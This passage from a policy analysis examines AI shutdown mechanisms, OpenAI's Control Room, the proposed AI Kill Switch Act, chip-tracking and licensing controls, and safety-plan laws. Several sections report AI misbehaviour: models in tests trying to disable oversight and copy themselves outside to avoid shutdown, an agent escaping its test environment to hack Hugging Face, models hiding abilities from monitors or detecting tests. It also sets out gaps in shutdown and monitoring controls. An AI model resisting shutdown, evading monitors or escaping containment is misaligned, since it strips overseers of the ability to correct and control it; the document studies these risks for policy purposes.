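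Supporters reply that the controls are meant for the leading models, which are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that FlexHEG could govern only the frontier of AI, and they designed its rules to be changed as the technology develops. This is a reasonable defence of a system meant to slow the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but the system offers little help a few years later, when many developers can produce the same ability on ordinary equipment.

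The controls also need chipmakers to cooperate. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing chips, so persuading Nvidia would no longer be enough. Most companies still depend on a few advanced factories, which gives governments some control over new designs. China is trying to end that dependence, and Ansari finds that experts disagree about whether its chips are generations behind or close to recent Western ones. A buyer who dislikes foreign licences would have a reason to choose a Chinese chip even if it were slower.

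O'Gara and colleagues see permission to sell to more countries as an incentive for chipmakers, as IAPS did with location checks. They concede that a government would need extremely high confidence in the checks before it relaxed its export controls, and no current mechanism comes close. Chips from makers who refuse to take part would need external checks such as traffic recording, which inspectors can install only in countries that let them in.

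## Can an AI system be shut down on command?

A developer can stop a model on its own servers in under a minute. The US has no law written to let the government order such a halt, and a bill that would create one has not left committee. Nvidia says its chips have no remote off switch and should not have one.

### Three meanings of "kill switch"

People use the same name for a developer halting its own hosted model, a government ordering that halt, and a chipmaker disabling chips it has already sold.

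A developer shuts down a hosted model by stopping the programs that run the model's weights on the developer's servers. The developer needs to know everywhere the model is running and be able to stop it without the model's cooperation. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks using files, accounts and other computers, so an agent might be able to access a badly placed shutdown switch. In Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the kill switch bill, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down.

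A government that orders a halt relies on the developer's equipment. It also needs someone at the company who can act on the order at any hour, and a way to check that the system has fully stopped. The check could reveal a partial shutdown, such as a company closing its public service while its own staff keep using the model.

Disabling a chip remotely is much harder, because the chip sits in somebody else's building. Its firmware would have to accept a signed command to stop, and the command would have to reach it. Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, so it could presumably write an update that disabled a chip, but the owner would have to install it. An owner who expected a stop command could also disconnect the chip from the internet.

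### What OpenAI can stop in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including tests, data processing, and the practice tasks that agents attempt during training. It works alongside monitoring systems that look for unintended model behavior. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

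That is fast for a large organisation, but an agent that writes 100 word fragments a second would write another 3,500 in those 35 seconds, enough for dozens of short commands to other computers. The 35 seconds also start at the decision to shut the agent down, so they don't include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, which could be hours or days.

If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops too, so an intruder or a model that disabled the controller would halt the work rather than let it continue unsupervised. However, an ordinary software fault can also interrupt research. A laboratory can tolerate that more easily than a hospital that uses a model all day, so the design might not suit a public service.

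The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, not to the services OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, use by the company's own staff and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. Research models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese-language 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

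Keeping the model off the internet matters because a halt cannot stop programs or copies of the model that are already on outside computers. If an agent has installed a program on another company's server, that program is ordinary software and will keep running after the agent stops. OpenAI's central system also has no connection to the machines of anyone who has stolen a copy of the weights, or to the computers of people who have downloaded gpt-oss.

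### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI had been running an internal test of hacking ability, and the agent combined a GPT model with an unreleased one.

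Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little below the 10²⁶ in the old executive order. Measured in operations, the threshold would rise as computing got cheaper, doubling if the chip rented for $1 an hour.

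The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

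A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the bill, since it doesn't provide a hosted service. The bill could cover a large company that hosts someone else's open-weight model, but that company could shut down only its own copies. Ted Lieu seems to be thinking mainly of hosted models. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, reproduces an interview in which he argued for acting quickly because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

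Within the same 90 days, Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement also lists the ability to slow a model down, but the bill would only require the department to consider a graduated scheme, which could include slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version.

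Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could decide that one had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and its operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check by audit, remote data or inspection. These checks would catch a company that closed its public service but secretly kept the model running, provided the inspectors knew about all its data centres.

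Given those 15 days, an order could easily come long after the danger had started. A responsible developer would have halted the model by then. The power would matter most when a company disagreed that there was a problem, or preferred to keep earning money from the model.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could hardly afford to resist. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in $137 million a day and could pay the larger fine for a long time. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

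At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, or he would have to introduce it again. He would be better placed to promote it then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him chair of their caucus.

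A similar proposal has already stalled in the Senate. In September, Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026). Because a single senator can block such a request, Paul's objection is very weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

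### Would the bill have covered the cases that inspired it?

Homeland Security could order a halt only after a "covered incident". The bill defines four kinds:

| What happened | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| The system did something its developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
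| The system hid an ability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss of control: the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend | None |

All four exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and would stop looking for it if every discovery counted as an incident. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. It adds that the bill applies to systems companies offer to others, while part of the agent was an unreleased model.

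The department could reasonably respond that the bill says red-teaming takes place in "a controlled environment", and an agent that has broken into another company is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might decide that the whole episode was part of a test that went wrong. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence excluding any test that affects outsiders' computers.

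The sponsors also cite the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which they say the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". That case meets the bill's conditions even less well. The model had not resisted a shutdown, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. It had done what Amazon's researchers asked, so it would be hard to call this a loss of control. The sponsors' announcement describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill would apply only after something had gone wrong.

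The definition is otherwise very broad. An agent that ignored its instructions and gave customers unauthorised refunds would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum level of harm for such cases. A proportionate response would presumably be mild, but the company would still have to report the episode within 15 days. If companies took the definition literally, the department could receive many trivial reports alongside the few it needed to read.

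### Who decides, and what stops working

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal journal *Lawfare*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

The Lieu–Moran bill would let the Trump administration decide when to shut down an AI model, as Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. A government could use this power to punish or threaten a company it had quarrelled with. The bill would require a report to Congress after every order, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The company would also have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force during that time, and the request would fail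 if the department did not reply. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service offline for a week before any court looked at it, and the bill offers no compensation.

The sponsors' best answer is that the government already forced a model offline without such a law in June, when it put export controls on Fable 5. A law with deadlines and a right of appeal would probably be better than another improvised order. The sponsors also say the graduated scheme would let the government match its response to an incident's severity. That would work only if companies had built the finer controls beforehand, which is a good argument for making those controls mandatory instead of leaving them for the department to consider.

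Services that depend on a model pose a harder problem. If a hospital, a bank and a power company all use the same model, one order could interrupt all three, even if only one of them had been having trouble. The bill requires the department to consider, when writing its rules, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The department should also have to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself before issuing an emergency order.

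Moving customers to an earlier version would reduce that harm, but only if the older model can do the job. A power company that had never tried its software with the older model might first discover problems during an emergency. Regular drills could reveal them sooner. Developers could briefly switch a few willing customers to the backup and see what broke, much as companies already test backup generators.

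O'Grady (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that a required switch is a backdoor that would endanger the infrastructure it was meant to protect. The Clipper comparison does not fit hosted models very well. Clipper gave government agencies a way to listen to other people's calls, whereas under the bill an official would order a shutdown and the company's own staff would carry it out. Developers also need a way to stop their models whatever the law requires. Still, a single control that can stop every copy of a widely used model is an obvious target for attackers, and developers would have to guard it about as carefully as the model's weights.

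Supporters think the duty would help business as well as safety. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares it to brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects customers to trust developers who can stop their agents. This is plausible for a bank choosing an agent to handle payments. The argument is weaker for giving the government the power to stop agents, since customers may worry about losing the service through no fault of their own.

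### A remote off switch in a chip

The backdoor objection is much stronger for chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking exported chips, and said that, according to American experts, the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such technology, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

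Locating a chip and shutting it down are separate functions, and a timing check used to locate a chip gives the server no control over it. But a foreign buyer has good reason to ask what else the firmware can do. Much of Nvidia's security system is proprietary, so the company cannot easily prove that there is no hidden command. China's government also had an interest in raising doubts about an American product, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

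In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Some supporters of chip controls point out that people can already wipe a stolen phone remotely. Reber replied that the phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on and controls it, while somebody else would control a switch in a chip.

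Nvidia's security argument is sound, although the company also had a commercial reason to make it, because Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could turn off. If a million chips accepted stop commands signed with one key, anyone who stole the key could try to stop all of them at once, including those that run hospitals' and banks' systems. The chipmaker could limit the damage from one theft by giving each customer's chips a different key, but it would then have thousands of keys to protect.

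A live switch would also be least effective against the people it was meant to stop. A smuggler can keep chips off the internet and never receive the command, while an honest cloud company has to keep its machines connected to serve its customers. The honest company would therefore bear most of the risk of a stolen key or a mistaken command.

### Letting a licence run out

Supporters of operating licences reply that a chip slows down or stops by itself once its licence expires, so it does not need to receive a stop command. Disconnecting the chip therefore does not help a smuggler, and an attacker cannot stop it early by sending it a message.

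Attacks on the licence issuer would also cause damage more slowly. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates, about a thirtieth of all chips would need a new one each day. An attack that stopped the issuer from working for three days would leave about 10 per cent of chips without a valid licence, and owners could avoid this by renewing a week early. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, which would defeat the control but would not shut down services such as hospitals.

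However, licences cannot stop chips quickly. If the issuer stopped renewing licences for 100,000 chips, the chips would run for another 15 days on average. At the speed assumed above, they could do about 5 × 10²⁵ more operations in that time, half the number in a very large training run. One-day licences would cut this to less than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, but then a day-long outage could stop every chip whose owner had no licence in reserve.

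Licences also don't remove the political objection. A Chinese company whose chips needed a new American licence every month would still depend on American permission, though it would have more warning before its chips stopped working. Reber's criticism of secret backdoors would not apply to a published design that buyers could inspect. But whoever held the signing key could still stop the chips, and a buyer who distrusted the American government would have little reason to prefer expiring licences to an immediate kill switch.

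## What controls would governments require in chips?

The United States is close to requiring checks on whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have ended up in China. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, would let the Commerce Department choose the method. The method could be a timed electronic check or just a periodic count of the chips in a data centre. The bill would not require operating licences or off switches.

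### How restricted chips reach China

Export controls limit which products a seller may send abroad and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department sorts sensitive products into numbered classes, and a seller may need a licence to ship one to a particular country or customer. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a Malaysian company that bought a restricted chip legally could break American law by sending it on to China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the department currently decides case by case whether to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which are one generation behind Blackwell.

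Third countries are the weak point, because a buyer there can look legitimate until the chips have been diverted. In March 2026 federal prosecutors brought an indictment over an alleged diversion scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of AI hardware. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has had more political effect. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes Megaspeed as an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at "some of the boxes" during inspections.

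In November 2026 Huang stepped down after reports that he had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and he says he never gave her confidential information. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that he returned after President Trump vouched for him, that federal investigators are looking into rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Lawmakers and advocates thought the affair made new chip laws more likely, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026).

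Huang has also changed his account of the smuggling, so Nvidia can no longer argue that the Chip Security Act addresses a problem that doesn't exist. When the bill first appeared in May 2025, he told reporters there was "no evidence" that Nvidia's AI chips were going to China illegally, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers were "being smuggled with our chips in it".

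Huang gave no estimate of the number of chips involved. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believes that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. That could be true even if a great many chips had reached China, because successful smugglers avoid the seller's suspicion. This is a good argument for a check that does not depend on what the seller believes.

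### How the Chip Security Act changed

Michigan congressman Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It would have required, within 180 days, that every exported advanced AI chip have a built-in way to verify its location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 had longer deadlines and allowed a choice of methods, according to Rehman, a blogger who compared the two texts. In June, Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the House's defence bill.

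| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline once law | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the check must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as the department's own report recommends |
| Permitted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Audits, company declarations, timing checks or others, as the department decides | The same |

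The longer deadline appeared in the drafts before the choice of methods did. An August draft from the US House of Representatives (2025) already allowed one year but still required a mechanism that "permits location verification". Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible, though the drafts alone cannot show it.

### What the June version would require

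Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the department would first study the options and send Congress a report recommending methods within 210 days after the bill became law. It would have to propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, those deadlines would fall in late July 2027, late September 2027 and January 2028.

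The report would matter more than most such studies, because the final requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" its recommendations. A department that wanted a less demanding rule could recommend less demanding methods, and would then have no duty to require more. It could also set different methods for different regions and companies, so a new reseller near the Chinese border might need electronic checks while an established cloud company in Germany only had to count its stock.

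The rules would apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres whenever somebody exports them, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and chips already abroad would apparently be exempt until somebody moved them. A smuggler who bought chips in California and hid them in a shipment of other goods would escape the checks unless the manufacturer had built the checks into every chip it sold. The amendment leaves open who must do the checking. It exempts companies that only manufacture chips for others, as TSMC does, and tells the department to ask the public who else the duty should cover.

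Both versions of Huizenga's bill limit the first round of rules to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so the department could not use those rules to require a sealed enclosure or a new kind of chip invented later. The June version adds that it does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The May 2025 bill required licence holders to tell the government promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. Under the June version, the final rule "may" include a duty to report, but does not have to. That duty could start earlier than in the May bill, when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and a reasonable time for repairs has passed. If the department used this power, an owner whose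 chips stopped responding to checks might have to report it even if nobody had evidence of a crime.

The bill would also let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Under the first version, it could demand the necessary information only from companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. The June version extends this to almost anyone involved with the chips, including designers, distributors and the people who guard them. The register may be one of the bill's most useful provisions, since any inspectors would need one.

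The largest cut was to the second stage. The May 2025 bill required the department to study stronger measures, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department found such measures appropriate, it had to require them within two years of the study. The June version drops both examples and changes "shall" to "may". With the bill in force from January 2027, the first study could arrive as late as January 2029 and the resulting requirement, if any, in January 2031, by which time AI chips are likely to have gone through several generations.

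The June text also says that nothing in the section may be read as directing the department to require kill switches or geofencing, which makes a device stop working outside a permitted area. This is weaker than a ban, because the department keeps its powers under other export laws, and a future Commerce Secretary could argue that those powers are enough to require either one. But the clause shows that Congress wants this bill to help find out where chips have gone without disabling them.

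### What the choice of method does to enforcement

An audit shows that the chips were in the building on the day they were counted. The bill calls for "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved location, but doesn't specify who does the counting or how much warning the customer gets. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner can rearrange the building before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the case of the smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia supports the objection. The department could write surprise visits into its rules, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

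The frequency of checks also matters. Suppose a smuggler moves 10,000 chips to China the day after an annual audit. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations before the next audit, enough for a very large training run. A weekly timing check would detect the move after about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Company declarations, which the bill calls "attestations", are another option. They are statements by people, unlike the signed reports that chips produce. An American company or its subsidiary would periodically confirm that it could account for all its chips. The department would first have to be satisfied that the company kept continuous control of them, including during repairs and disposal. This suits an American cloud company that runs its own data centres in Europe or Asia, because it has a great deal to lose from a false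 statement, which would violate the export control law.

The same clause lets other organisations make these declarations if the department considers them reliable. However, the condition about continuous control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a trusted foreign company would have to meet it. The department should settle this in its rules, because a declaration is less reliable when the government would struggle to punish the signer for a false one, as it would with a shell company in Singapore that can disappear.

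Timing checks are the only listed method that gets evidence from the chip itself. They require a "trusted landmark server" and secure software or firmware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might qualify if one of Nvidia's servers times a signed reply. If it doesn't qualify, the department could still approve it under a catch-all clause for any mechanism that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

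The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents the flexibility as an advantage, partly because audits suit offline data centres. It adds that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are. It would be sensible to use surprise audits for customers with offline data centres, let American cloud companies make declarations, and require timing checks from everyone else. But the bill would also let the department accept a yearly inventory from a distributor with no record of honest dealing. Because an inventory counts as a "chip security mechanism" by definition, it would be hard to challenge in court as too weak.

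All the methods raise an alarm that somebody then has to act on. If the department can't disable the chips, it can still stop further sales to the buyer and prosecute anyone within reach. These measures have limited effect, as they did when Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed and stopped selling to it, which did nothing about the chips Megaspeed already had.

The department must also be willing to act. Reuters reports that a growing number of lawmakers have criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. The blacklist already exists and needs no new technology. A department reluctant to use it could be equally reluctant to demand the strictest checks on chips.

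### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsors the bill and sits on the House science committee.

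Foster has an interest in the bill, nobody at Nvidia put the remark in writing, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions. But the remark fits what Nvidia has done since. Nvidia now requires many of its foreign cloud customers to run location software, so it can hardly argue that such software is infeasible. A fairer criticism is that timing checks, at least, have not been tested on owners who cheat.

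The association's objection is also much stronger against the first bill than against the later ones. Fitting every exported chip with location verification within 180 days would have been very hard, particularly for smaller chipmakers with no equivalent of Fleet Intelligence. By the time the association wrote, the committee's version allowed a year and accepted audits. Audits can be expensive and easy to fool, but they are feasible because inspectors can count the chips in a building.

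Security specialists worry more that the checks could expose chips to outside control or attack than that they might not work. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, objects to any built-in control that somebody other than the owner can operate. A timing check gives nobody such control, but manufacturers would have to add new firmware to very large numbers of machines, and a mistake in it could give attackers a way in. Because of this risk, the bill requires any study of stronger mechanisms to consider whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities.

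The department's register of chips could be a more tempting target than the firmware, because a complete list of where America's most advanced chips are and who uses them would be valuable to spies, thieves and competitors. Under both of Huizenga's texts, the department must prioritize confidentiality when it develops the later, stronger mechanisms, and the June text adds cybersecurity. Neither text applies that requirement specifically to the register.

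Some of the bill's supporters would make money from it. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and make location verification "a core element" of export controls. GeoComply sells location technology, so its assurance that the technology is ready deserves some suspicion. But researchers with nothing to sell have reached a similar conclusion about timing, including the Georgetown group whose simulations compared location verification with physical inspections. GeoComply's financial interest is a better reason to examine which products the department approves, because a system built to catch gamblers who hide their location may not stop a smuggler who controls the whole building.

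Huang conceded in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for industry and government to work in partnership. The same point also supports a legal duty for chipmakers to check their customers, because a chipmaker that checks carefully loses sales to one that does not, unless the law requires both to do it.

### Where the bill stands

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its sponsors' best chance of passing it is through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, congressional negotiators moved to add three measures on chips and China to the bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House advanced its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included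 in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

On 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing began, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time he had signalled support for the measures. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that the combined text could appear within days.

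Of the two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips.

Leaders have agreed and passage now looks likely, but it still requires a vote. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The House version also contains disputed measures unrelated to chips, including a bill on voter eligibility. People outside the negotiations cannot yet know whether the final Chip Security Act will match the June amendment. Faisal describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods.

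### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Audits, declarations and timing checks would all miss a Chinese developer who rents American chips abroad over the internet, because the chips never move. Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in his opening statement (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

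A big company can afford to rent a very large amount of computing. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad before the US government tightened the rules.

The Chip Security Act barely addresses illegal access to chips. Under the June version, the department's first study would look for ways to detect whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. The register would record a chip's current user, which might mean the cloud company or its customer, depending on how the department defines "user".

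The Commerce Department tried to close the gap in November 2026 with a rule on remote access, which depends on identifying cloud companies' customers. Such checks are harder to make reliable than location checks, because a Chinese developer can rent through a newly registered company with a Singapore address. A cloud company may also rent to a business that resells the computing time. The cloud company would need to ask who owns its customers, where their payments come from and whether they resell.

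Congress is considering laws on the same subject. Reuters describes a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department tools to stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad, and Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act now contains language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick. A later administration can withdraw a department's rule far more easily than it can persuade Congress to repeal a law.

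Foster is planning a bill that would go further and require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Unlike a location check, a licence could help stop forbidden customers from renting chips. If a cloud company in Malaysia kept renting to them, the issuer could refuse to renew the licences for the company's chips. But the issuer would still have to find out who the customers were, and a refusal would also cut off the company's legitimate customers.

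If the chips enforced the licences themselves, Foster's plan would also go well beyond what Congress has been willing to require in the Chip Security Act. The June version does not direct the department to require controls that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a product, and slowing down a chip that lacks a valid licence would be such a control. Foster would have to persuade colleagues who have just written that clause, and foreign buyers who dislike even location checks.

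### Chips made in China

None of these controls applies to chips that Chinese companies design, make and use in China. American officials cannot audit the data centres, and the manufacturers have no reason to build chips that respond to an American landmark server or accept an American licence. Better checks on Nvidia's chips could help Chinese chipmakers, because developers who can no longer get smuggled or rented American hardware will have to buy something else. The Chinese government has nevertheless denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains.

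Legal sales have shrunk. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Another 18 months without Blackwell would therefore have less effect on what Chinese developers can buy legally than it first appears. It would affect smuggling more, because smugglers can charge more when the gap between the best legal chip and the best American one is wider.

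The MATCH Act is the only one of the three bills that tries to limit China's own chip production. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls. During negotiations, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China into a requirement for American permission. Because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, that requirement could still give the American government some say over whether Chinese factories can keep using them. The act would take effect slowly, and it depends on allies who have money at stake. China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue this year.

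The Chip Security Act has a provision for when buyers outside China can choose Chinese chips instead of American ones. The June version requires the Commerce Department to assess every year how competitive foreign chips have become. The department could then waive the checks on American chips, but only if it found that the checks put an undue burden on American companies and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with the spread of foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

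This waiver makes sense because if a Malaysian data centre replaced its Nvidia chips with Chinese ones to avoid the checks, the United States would lose both the sale and any knowledge of where the chips were. But buyers would also know about the waiver, and could push for weaker checks by threatening to switch long before Chinese chips were good enough to replace American ones.

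## Can developers be held to limits on their models?

The European Union and California can already fine a large developer that fails to write or follow a safety plan. But the developer decides most of what goes into the plan. Regulators also struggle to check whether a company has followed its plan, because the evidence is on the company's machines and the newest models can often detect when they are being tested.

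### Safeguards and plans

Some rules require a particular safeguard and specify how well it must work. China comes closest to this. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover both open and closed models and, as Özcan and colleagues describe them, deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In 2024, the Chinese committee TC260 issued a technical standard that set numerical thresholds for the content rules. A chatbot should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones.

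An inspector can check those numbers quickly. But many of the forbidden questions are political, and a good score on plainly worded questions is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

Western lawmakers have mostly required developers to make plans instead of requiring particular safeguards. A developer has to study what could go wrong, write down what it will do about it, and then do it. This leaves room for better technology, whereas a law requiring the classifiers of early 2025 would have fixed in place a design that soon had a much cheaper replacement. The drawback is that a company can make its plan easy to follow by promising very little.

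| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
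| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Unknown |

None of the three enacted laws names a safeguard that every model must have.

### The European Act and its code

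The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and guard against theft of the model. The Act does not specify whether the developer should reduce the risks with refusal training, classifiers or filtered data.

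A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Developers who sign its safety chapter set their own levels of acceptable risk and agree not to release a model that exceeds them. They also agree to use safeguards that withstand attacks. Examples in the chapter include filtering the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

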